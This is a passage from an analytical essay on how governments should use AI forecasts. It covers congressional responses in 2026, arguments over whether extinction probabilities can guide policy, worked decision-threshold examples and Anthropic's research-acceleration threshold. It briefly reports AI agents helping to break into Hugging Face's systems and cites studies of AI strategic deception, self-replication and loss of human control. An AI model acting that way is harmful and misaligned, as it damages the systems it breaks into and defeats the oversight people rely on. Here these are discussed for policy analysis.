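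The fullest response was the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department wrote safety rules. A plan for a new department probably took longer than two weeks to prepare, so the warnings may have affected the bill's timing more than its content.

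None of this persuaded the people who controlled the agenda. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and signaled that the House would not act before its six-week election recess. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. At the end of September, Trump and Johnson met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that Trump described as "morally binding".

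The warnings also had the faults Kent had found in words. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which was about three or four years away. The opening line of Solender's first article put the danger "in the next decade", which could mean ten years. A senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. But Coxon had written only that AI "could" kill everyone, so it isn't clear what probability the lawmaker was rejecting. If it was 90%, Coxon's colleague who said "greater than 10 percent" may have rejected it too.

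Three weeks later, on September 30, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that AI companies were starting to train AI to do the whole research process. "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028," he said. This was an elicited probability, rounded and labeled as a guess, though it matched the forecast he had published in August with the help of his team's model. He asked for far more openness from AI companies and a cut in the share of computing power they spend on AI research, from around half to something like 10%.

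There is little sign that the figure changed anything. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, had announced his liability bill the day before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), and it contained neither of Kokotajlo's requests. The hearing was about AI agents that break into computer systems, and its central example was the July attack in which some 700 OpenAI agents helped compromise the company Hugging Face (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). When Kokotajlo described AIs being put in charge of making other AIs, the senators began to argue about China, and they could have had the same argument if he had said 30% or 2031.

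Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, gave similar advice but no probability. He said the leading companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. A senator couldn't have told from this whether the two witnesses agreed.

Kokotajlo's figure of "50% by the end of 2028" was out of date within six weeks, when Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027. Senators who had written it down then had a number he no longer believed. His vaguer remark in the same testimony, that it "could happen any year now", needed no correction, but nobody could have learned from it that his view had changed.

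The two events differed in too many other ways for the contrast between them to show that words move politicians more than numbers do. Coxon had given up a job and a stake in the company to speak, and several colleagues who still worked there supported him. He predicted everyone's death, whereas Kokotajlo's 50% referred to a stage of research that few voters have heard of. Coxon also spoke first, and by the time Kokotajlo testified, many members had already taken a position and the House had gone home to campaign.

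The September alarm also had causes other than Coxon's post. OpenAI announced its proof of the Navier-Stokes problem on the same day, and AI companies had been disclosing break-ins by their agents since July. Some members of Congress were worried even earlier. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable in April that turned to fears of destruction as each member spoke. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote in their letter that the hacks had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. Past events seem to have persuaded these two senators, at least, more than either kind of forecast did.

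The alarm had not yet led to a law. In October, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) described Congress and the president as far from consensus on what government should do. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that bills on issues from copyright to kill switches were still in committee and that members were planning for the new Congress in January.

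## Are some AI probabilities too unreliable to inform policy?

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction at more than 10%, an estimate nobody can score. Two years earlier, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued that governments should not base policy on such figures. Their argument is strong against treating a probability of extinction as a measurement but weaker against timeline forecasts, and much of it applies equally to informal judgment.

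### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. One is to use past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a set that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different set might change the estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. To estimate the risk of extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. We can't learn much from any of these about whether someone will build a superintelligent AI and lose control of it.

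Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no such theory for AI. Estimates based on how much computation the human brain does, such as Cotra's, are much shakier than the physics of asteroids and don't address loss of control.

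Forecasters then have only their own judgment to rely on, and their judgments differ enormously. These are the estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The highest figure in the table is at least a hundred times the lowest. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, with bonuses for success, but few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Individual researchers disagree even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with Yann LeCun's view that the risk is effectively zero.

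The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes the institute's survey of college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A follow-up survey gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Because the follow-up both added examples and changed the format, we can't tell which had more effect. Experts and superforecasters did not take part in the follow-up and might have shifted much less.

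An official who consults chatbots will see far less disagreement than one who consults AI researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models a standard survey question. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for 1,321 AI researchers asked the same question. Kauk doubts that the models reached their answers independently, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models probably learned the 10% figure from people without reproducing most of the disagreement among them.

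### Could a track record show whom to trust?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who can't explain a probability for a rare event can't earn trust by being right about other things either, because no record could be long enough. They imagine two forecasters who judge events with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that each forecaster needs about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for a 95% chance that the better one gets the better score.

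These figures are so large because the two forecasters judge different events. Most of the gap between their scores is then luck, since one may have drawn events that were easier to predict. If both judge the same events, that luck cancels out. They give identical answers to 99% of the questions and can differ only on events with a true probability below 1%.

The number of shared events needed depends on the better forecaster's average advantage per event, d, and on the variance of that advantage, v:

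N ≈ 1.645² × v / d²

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations for 95% confidence. If ε is the lowest probability the worse forecaster will state, here 0.01, then d and v are both about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score. Under the Brier score, d is about ε³/3 and v is about ε⁴/3.

| Forecasts needed | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate, different events | 100 million | 1 trillion |
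| Different events, including constants they leave out | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same events | 108,000 | 81,000 |

Of the roughly 100,000 shared events, only about 1,000 have a true probability below 1%. About five of those should happen, while the worse forecaster's answers imply about ten, so the whole comparison depends on a difference of about five events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* also compares forecasts by the difference in their scores on the same events, and allows a result of "no preference" when there is too little data.

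Even 100,000 events is far more than any real forecasting record contains. The geopolitical tournaments in which superforecasters became known had a little over 400 questions in four years. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organizers deliberately chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, so the two imaginary forecasters would have given the same answers to nearly all the questions.

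However, a test made up entirely of rare events would need only about 1,000 questions, and gross overestimates would show up with fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the forecasts look doubtful, because at least one event would happen about 95% of the time if the chances were really 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such overestimates undetectable. Their initial concern, that skill at judging ordinary rare events may not carry over to an unprecedented event, is harder to address.

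### Are the estimates inflated?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate can signal commitment among people who work on AI safety. Later forecasters may start from published medians and adjust them only slightly. The tournament partly supports the worry about who takes part. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, and that movement takes extinction risks very seriously. But only 9% of the superforecasters had, so attendance explains less about their estimates.

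Misplaced modesty can also inflate a probability estimate. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Anything below 5% seems overconfident to the friend, but the scientific estimate is about 0.007%.

Another of their reasons is less convincing. They think an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of a range, because the logarithmic score so severely punishes a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 1% or 10%. The best answer under either score is the average, about 3.7%. That is well above the middle value of 1%, but the scoring rule hasn't inflated it, because 3.7% is the forecaster's overall probability of the event. It is also the right figure for a minister who wants to weigh the expected harm.

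They mention that forecasters might also have reasons to guess too low, but find these less persuasive and leave them out. They also trust superforecasters more than AI experts. Results published after their essay showed that superforecasters in the same tournament had underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk, though it doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction.

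### What a government has to be able to explain

The last part of the argument is political. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government forbids companies to release AI models that anyone can download and modify, the companies and their users bear the burden, and they are entitled to a better reason than somebody's guess.

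With so many lives at stake, a small change in the guessed probability greatly changes the number of expected deaths. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which could justify almost any restriction. A 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

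A reader commenting on the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader also asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle is defensible as a way to decide who should suffer if the guess is wrong, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

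A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, argued that publishing probabilities makes forecasters accountable, because readers can see who is repeatedly surprised by AI and when opinion shifts. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By February 11 they gave 70%, and the invasion came on February 24. Meanwhile, news outlets published articles saying that Russia probably wouldn't invade, or that it wouldn't. An official would have done better relying on the Metaculus forecasts than on those articles. But wars have happened before and this question was settled within eleven weeks, so the example supports forecasts of AI's next year better than forecasts of extinction.

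Ajeya Cotra disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk but has some sympathy with their standard. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court that refuses to hear rumors even when they are informative. Such rules slow science down. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, perhaps 80 years before scientists broadly agreed. Cotra still thinks that relaxing governments' standards of evidence would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to careful AI regulation.

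She fears that AI will advance faster than researchers can study it. In a METR trial, early-2025 AI tools seemed to slow programmers down. When her colleagues there tried to test late-2025 tools, the experiment broke down because participants dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. She hopes that scientists can still agree on enough to justify serious technical standards in time.

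Governments could ask for a grade of the evidence instead of a probability. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of dangerous properties such as strategic deception and self-replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", mainly because experiments in artificial settings may not show what AI would do in real use. They stress that the phrase describes the evidence and doesn't mean the risk is unlikely, but many officials would surely think it does. The studies also covered only systems available up to mid-2025.

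Uuk and colleagues identify a problem with Narayanan and Kapoor's standard. Researchers can't responsibly run a realistic test of whether an AI would escape human control, so the evidence for the worst dangers may always look weak. Uuk and colleagues conclude that applying one threshold to every risk favors action on whichever dangers are easiest to study.

### What is a probability of doom for?

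Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what people want from these probabilities. Some predictions are small talk, others are bids for attention or reputation, and even a sincere and accurate one may not help anybody decide. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast would not have saved them, because they did not ask whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles.

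A minister can't work out what to do from a 10% probability of AI catastrophe alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the danger is very high, dislikes trading such numbers. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes his alternative, which is to ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

The figure also depends on what governments do. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a low chance of an asteroid disaster might assume that someone will deflect the asteroid, so the low chance would be a bad reason to cancel the deflection. AI forecasts have the same problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), some panelists expected earlier disasters to lead to protective rules, so they doubted that a catastrophe would become large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. A government that skipped those rules because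 the panelists' numbers were low would undermine the forecast.

Conditional forecasts avoid some of this trouble. The panel's median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2100 if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and 10% if rapidly. A minister can at least see that the experts think the risk depends heavily on the speed of progress. But a law slowing AI might not cut the risk fivefold, because a world where AI happens to progress slowly may differ from one where a government holds it back.

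Harford sees more promise in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters predict harms of many sizes, from a thousand deaths upward. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Forecasts of the smaller harms will provide a track record, which is useful because nobody can learn from being wrong about the largest ones.

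That record probably couldn't reveal much about extinction. titotal cites a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls followed a clear mathematical pattern. Extending the pattern to the death of all humans gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But the data covered a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the extension covers a further ten-millionfold range. Even a slight departure from the pattern could make the probability 1,000 times lower.

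### How much of the argument applies to timelines?

Timeline models do better on several of these tests. Their probabilities are mostly in the middle of the scale, where track records are more informative about accuracy. Suppose one forecaster gives 60% to each of a series of independent events, another gives 30%, and the true probability is 60%. After about 30 events, there is a 95% chance that the first forecaster has the better score under either scoring rule. Scores on AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so forecasts on 30 benchmarks in one year would provide less evidence than forecasts on 30 independent events, but forecasters could still build a useful record within a few years.

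Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. They think that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of future skill, and that forecasts need less justification when the policy is cheaper, such as preparing for disruption to jobs. But they object that the milestones are poorly defined. More than 1,300 Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it hardly mattered, because the question defined parity by performance in exams. The AI Futures Project's "automated coder" milestone is closer to what a government cares about, but it depends on whether a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI, which outsiders can't easily see.

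The trends also require less extrapolation. In the earlier example, going from a 3-hour time horizon to one work-year is a 667-fold increase, far smaller than titotal's ten-millionfold. The greater danger is that conditions will change along the way, as with the IMF's fiscal multipliers.

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply once a model gets to takeoff, because modelers have neither past cases nor an established theory to go on. A ministry could reasonably use a scored forecast of next year's AI to plan a testing agency and still refuse to ban anything on the basis of a simulated takeoff. An early arrival date also doesn't show that AI will be dangerous. A minister who accepts that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 still needs a separate argument about whether people could control it.

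### Does informal judgment escape?

An adviser who calls extinction "speculative" also lacks a reference class, theory or track record to support that judgment. Leaving out the number doesn't remove the judgment about how likely the harm is. Governments still act as if the risk were large enough to justify restrictions when they impose a ban, and too small when they decline to restrict AI.

Nassim Taleb attacked forecasting tournaments as useless for extreme events and favored precaution against disasters that could spread through a whole system. In response, Tetlock and colleagues argued that someone still has to decide which dangers deserve precaution, or anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or a particle collider. In their view, that decision rests on an unstated probability.

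They concede that training forecasters may help less as events become rarer. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Probability Conflation* that expert judgment fails to reflect extreme risks at all. If they are right, informal advice from the same experts also fails to reflect those risks.

Tetlock and colleagues also give a hypothetical example in which forecasting skill helps a very cautious government only a little. To catch 84% of real threats, the government must accept false alarms in 50% of harmless cases if it relies on superforecasters and 67% if it relies on ordinary forecasters. To catch 99%, it must accept false alarms in 90% of harmless cases with superforecasters and 96% with ordinary forecasters, so it raises the alarm about nearly everything with either group.

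Other institutions act on guesses about events that can happen only once. worldspiritsockpuppet, in *how do we make uncertainty usable*, gives the example of investors, who allow for the chance that a particular company will go bankrupt when they value its shares. But investors can learn from thousands of other bankruptcies, and they lose money when they misjudge the odds. People who estimate the risk from AI have no similar record to learn from and no similar penalty for being wrong, whether they write "10%" or "a serious danger".

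Informal advice often comes with reasons a minister can repeat in public, which is a strength by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard. A survey average doesn't, and they want governments to ignore it. They also want forecasters to publish the evidence and method behind each number. A ministry could ask for the same from an adviser who only describes a risk with an adjective such as "serious".

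## When does an error in a forecast change the decision?

Governments sometimes have to act on probabilities that nobody can justify well. The size of error that would change their decision depends on what the available measures cost and how much damage they prevent.

### Three options and two thresholds

Suppose an AI milestone would cause a loss of 100 if it arrived within two years and the government had done nothing. Full preparation costs 10 and removes the loss. A partial measure costs 2 and cuts the loss to 40. These are invented figures, and the unit could be billions of dollars. If p is the chance that the milestone arrives within two years, the expected costs are:

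- **Wait:** 100p
- **Partial measure:** 2 + 40p
- **Full preparation:** 10

The partial measure beats waiting when 2 + 40p is less than 100p, which means p is above 2/60, or about 3.3%. It beats full preparation when 2 + 40p is less than 10, which means p is below 20%. A minister who wants the lowest expected cost should wait below 3.3%, take the partial measure between 3.3% and 20%, and prepare fully above 20%.

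| Chance of arrival | Wait | Partial measure | Full preparation | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 2.8 | 10 | Wait |
| 5% | 5 | 4 | 10 | Partial |
| 15% | 15 | 8 | 10 | Partial |
| 18% | 18 | 9.2 | 10 | Partial |
| 60% | 60 | 26 | 10 | Full |

If one adviser says 5% and another says 18%, the minister can ignore the disagreement, because both figures favor the partial measure. The gap between 2% and 5% is much smaller, but those two figures favor different decisions.

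### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the best estimate the evidence supports is 15%, which makes the partial measure the right choice, at an expected cost of 8. If a model forecasts 2% with high confidence and the minister believes it, the government waits, and the expected cost is 15, which is 7 higher than under the partial measure. If the model instead forecasts 60% with high confidence, the government prepares fully at a cost of 10, which is only 2 higher.

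The 2% forecast costs 3.5 times as much as the 60% forecast, although it is much closer to 15%. Both of the usual scores penalize the 60% forecast more. It adds about 0.20 to the expected Brier score, while the 2% forecast adds less than 0.02. Under the logarithmic score, the additions are 0.43 for the 60% forecast and 0.18 for the 2% forecast. A ministry that chose forecasters only by their scores could end up with the ones whose mistakes cost it most.

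Much of the damage comes from how confidently the modelers stated the 2%. If they had said there was an even chance that their model was badly wrong, and that the probability would then be 28%, the minister could have averaged the two figures to get 15% and taken the partial measure.

### "Possible but unlikely"

An informal adviser looks at the same evidence and says the milestone is "possible but unlikely" within two years. On the UN climate panel's scale, "unlikely" means a chance below 33%, a range in which any of the three options could be the best choice. A minister who focuses on "unlikely" will wait, at an expected cost of 15. One who focuses on "possible" and worries about the loss of 100 will prepare fully and pay 10. One who takes the phrase as a reason for a cheap precaution will pay 8, the lowest of the three.

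If ministers were equally likely to react in each of these ways, the average cost would be 11. That is better than acting on the confident forecast of 2%, slightly worse than acting on the confident forecast of 60%, and worse than acting on an honest forecast of 15%. The vague advice lets the minister use their own judgment of what is at stake. But the adviser might have used the same words for a 1% or 30% chance, when the best choice would have been different.

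Informal advice works better when the adviser recommends an action. An adviser who says "Take the cheap precaution now" only has to judge that the probability is between 3.3% and 20%, which an experienced person may be able to do without a model. But the minister still can't tell whether the adviser would change the recommendation if the costs changed.

### Policies that hold up across many models

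Ministers often have several models that disagree and no good way to choose between them. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for this situation. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, describes the method.

Robust decision making starts from the policies, whereas a conventional analysis settles on the best forecast and then looks for the best policy given that forecast. Analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which it does badly, and redesign it to do better in them. They don't have to agree in advance on how likely those conditions are. When RAND researchers studied a water agency in Southern California, they found that its long-term plan would do badly mainly if the climate became drier, imported supplies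 shrank and less rain reached the groundwater. The managers then knew to watch for those conditions, even though they didn't know which climate forecast was right.

Analysts often measure a policy's performance by its regret, which is how much more it costs than the best policy under the same assumptions. Here is the regret for each option in the example.

| Model's probability | Wait | Partial measure | Full preparation |
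|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 15% | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 30% | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 16 | 0 |

Suppose the minister will accept any policy whose regret is never above 5. If the models' forecasts range from 2% to 30%, only the partial measure qualifies. If one more model forecasts 60%, no policy qualifies, and the analysts have to look for a new option, such as a partial measure that the government can expand quickly.

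This also shows a weakness of the method, because a single extreme model changed the answer. Analysts who leave that model out must think it too unlikely to matter, which is the kind of rough probability judgment they hoped to avoid. The problem is serious for AI. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the data on time horizons, and their dates for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from 2026 to never.

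### Waiting for evidence

A government can also wait a few months for better evidence and then decide, rather than do nothing for two years, as we have assumed so far. This is most valuable when the government couldn't undo the step it is considering. Robert Pindyck, the critic of climate models, developed this idea with Avinash Dixit in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), which treats the option to postpone an irreversible investment as valuable.

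Suppose the chance of arrival is still 15%, the government can't recover money it spends on full preparation, and evidence in six months will show whether the milestone is coming. If there would still be time to prepare then, the government should wait and spend the 10 only if the milestone is coming. The expected cost is 15% of 10, or 1.5, far less than the 8 for taking only the partial measure. If the government could get its money back, it would have no reason to wait, because it could prepare at once and reclaim the 10 if the milestone wasn't coming.

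The milestone might arrive before the government has time to respond, however. Call the chance of that x. The two sensible plans then cost:

- **Wait for the evidence, then prepare fully if needed:** 100x + 10(0.15 − x)
- **Take the partial measure now, then prepare fully if needed:** 2 + 40x + 10(0.15 − x)

Acting now is cheaper when x, the chance that the milestone arrives before the government could respond, is above 3.3%, the same threshold as before. If x is 5%, acting now costs 5 and the other plan costs 6. The minister therefore needs an estimate of x, which a median date doesn't give.

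Evidence about AI can arrive quickly. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts within days of METR's November assessment. A government that had waited from August until then would have had a much better basis for an irreversible decision, but three months less to prepare.

### Can a government hedge between short and long timelines?

titotal had advised plans that hold up however AI develops. One defender of the *AI 2027* forecast largely agreed, at least about avoiding actions that would backfire if AI took decades.

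The writer on AI governance who doubted that good all-purpose plans exist also warned that officials may act too late if they wait for better forecasts, or act on a bad forecast if they move early. The writer thought the harm from ignoring a short timeline could justify acting on one, but conceded that governments might lose more by overreacting. If officials warn of an imminent danger that doesn't appear, people may ignore their next warning.

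Suppose the only compromise available in the worked example costs 8 and cuts the loss to 60. It is never the cheapest option, because it is cheaper than waiting only when the probability is above 20%, and cheaper than full preparation only when it is below 3.3%. The minister therefore has to choose between waiting, which is cheaper below 10%, and preparing fully, which is cheaper above it. Forecasts of 5% and 18% now lead to opposite decisions. The confident forecast of 60% does no harm when the right figure is 15%, since both lead to full preparation. If a better compromise were available, the forecast would not need to be as accurate.

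Neither side has shown how good the hedges for AI are, and the answer probably varies by policy. An agency that tests AI systems would be useful whether advanced AI is three years away or fifteen. A pause on AI development is much harder to justify if the danger is fifteen years away.

### When a short timeline justifies a race

A forecast can also lead a government to prepare in the wrong way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that AI could match people at complex office work by 2027 and that the free world's survival was at stake. In response, Kannegieter (2024) warned in *AI Timelines and National Security* that leaders who believed this could justify almost anything to win, including nationalizing AI companies and shutting out foreign researchers. He compared this belief to the domino theory, the Cold War fear that if one country became communist its neighbors would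 follow, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam.

Kannegieter doubted the 2027 date and hoped that a longer timeline would give countries time to build trust and make AI safer. Events since then have made the date look more plausible, but his argument about racing doesn't depend on the date. Officials can also talk themselves into a race without any numbers, just as believers in the domino theory acted on it without needing a probability.

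The date alone doesn't favor a race. The AI Futures Project also expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and it calls for a pause and an international agreement. The decision depends on what each response would cost. Suppose full preparation in the worked example means racing, and a rival's reaction raises its cost from 10 to 30. The probability needed to justify racing then rises from 20% to 70%. Even a minister who believed the 60% forecast should take the partial measure, because its expected cost is 26 rather than 30. A ministry may therefore be checking the less important number if it checks a forecast carefully but guesses at the cost of its policies.

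### Anthropic's factor of 2

In the worked example, a small error near a threshold does little harm, because the options on either side are almost equally good. At 21%, full preparation costs 10 and the partial measure costs 10.4. Small errors matter more when an institution has written a number into its rules, so that a set of obligations begins just above it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains such a number. Under the version in force since July 8, 2026, AI has crossed the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It has also crossed the threshold if progress is "dramatically" accelerating. That second test has two main parts:

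- The company observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI gave such help.
- Automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, so doubling the rate of progress means it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in the same time.

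In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that it hadn't reached a doubling. According to SiliconANGLE, it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from a private indicator, just short of a doubling. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", while Anthropic considered its own private estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR still found it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold.

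In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 means growth of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. METR thought a factor of 1.3 to 3 was plausible for October, which corresponds to growth of 17-fold to 729-fold.

The baseline is uncertain too. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was. A baseline 10% faster than the one behind the 1.97 would lower the factor to 1.79, and one 10% slower would raise it to 2.19.

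Anthropic has also changed what the factor of 2 refers to. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the threshold at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The July version uses a different baseline and is based on the actual or expected pace of progress rather than on what a model could do. Anthropic acknowledges in the list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". An official who saw only that the threshold was still a factor of 2 would not know that the test had changed.

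This factor measures the overall pace of progress, not how much faster researchers work, and the policy warns against confusing the two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to make researchers about 10 times faster to double the overall pace, because progress also depends on computing power and new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal polls, so the company would have passed a factor of 2 long ago if the factor measured researchers' speed.

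### What would have changed at 2

Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic's policy commits it to delaying AI development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that any competitors that will soon have one can all make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The delay would last until Anthropic can make that argument too.

A more immediate effect is on outside review. If a risk report covers a model above the threshold and has significant redactions, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer the full text and ask for public comments within 30 days. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, but its review appeared on November 5, almost three months after the August report. A finding of 2 might have led to outside review several weeks earlier and extended it to the rest of the report. Those weeks could matter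 to a government trying to follow a company that may be improving its AI twice as fast as before.

Even with METR's evidence, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. In early November, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thought it already had. The threshold's wording allows both views. By METR's figures, the overall pace was about double, but AI's own contribution was only about 1.7 times. That meets the threshold if automation only has to be a substantial cause of the doubling, but not if AI has to double the pace by itself.

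### A threshold in words

Anthropic could instead have promised to act when "AI is dramatically speeding up our research". With no number to miss by 0.03, the company would have had no reason to argue over decimals, but outsiders could not easily have shown that it had passed the threshold. METR could point out how close Anthropic was to the actual limit because that limit was a number.

Other parts of the policy already rely on words. One threshold covers AI that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The company also grades its overall risks in words. In August it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers could tell that the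 rating had risen, but not how much the risk had grown or how close it was to "moderate".

Verbal grades can also rest on weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report in which Anthropic had called the risk from automated research "very low". METR agreed with the grade, but only because of evidence from outside the report. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

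Anthropic's numerical threshold still requires judgment. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's definitions have grown from simple statements into more specific ones. The current definition still depends on what Anthropic "expects", what is "plausible" and what counts as "substantially".

A government could keep the threshold of 2 but act on the chance that the true factor is above it. Suppose the loss of 100 in the worked example would follow from a true factor above 2, and estimates of the factor are about as uncertain as the one from Anthropic's benchmark index, whose 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of 1.5 leaves about a 3.5% chance that the true factor is above 2, just enough to justify the partial measure. The chance reaches 20%, the threshold for full preparation, at an estimate of about 1.75.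 At an estimate of 1.97, the chance is about 46%, so a government with those costs should already have prepared fully, even if the estimate never reached 2.

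## How should a government audit an AI forecast before using it?

An audit is a structured check of a forecast by people who didn't make it. The UK government and US bank regulators already have rules for auditing models, and most of them suit AI forecasts. An audit can find coding errors, hidden opinions and false precision, but it can't show that AI will reach a milestone on the forecast date. Informal advice needs a comparable check, because otherwise officials can escape scrutiny by relying on advisers instead of models.

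### The rules in force in 2026

After the West Coast rail franchise failure, Nicholas Macpherson, then the most senior official at the UK Treasury, reviewed how departments checked their models. His 2013 review led to a handbook for government analysts, whose current edition is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). It requires someone other than the analyst to check every piece of analysis, however quick or simple. Most of its other rules are "comply or explain". Analysts should log each assumption, how reliable it is, how much it affects the result and who approved it. They should also plan regular reviews or set a "sunset date" after which nobody should use the model. Departments should publish a list of their most important models at least once a year.

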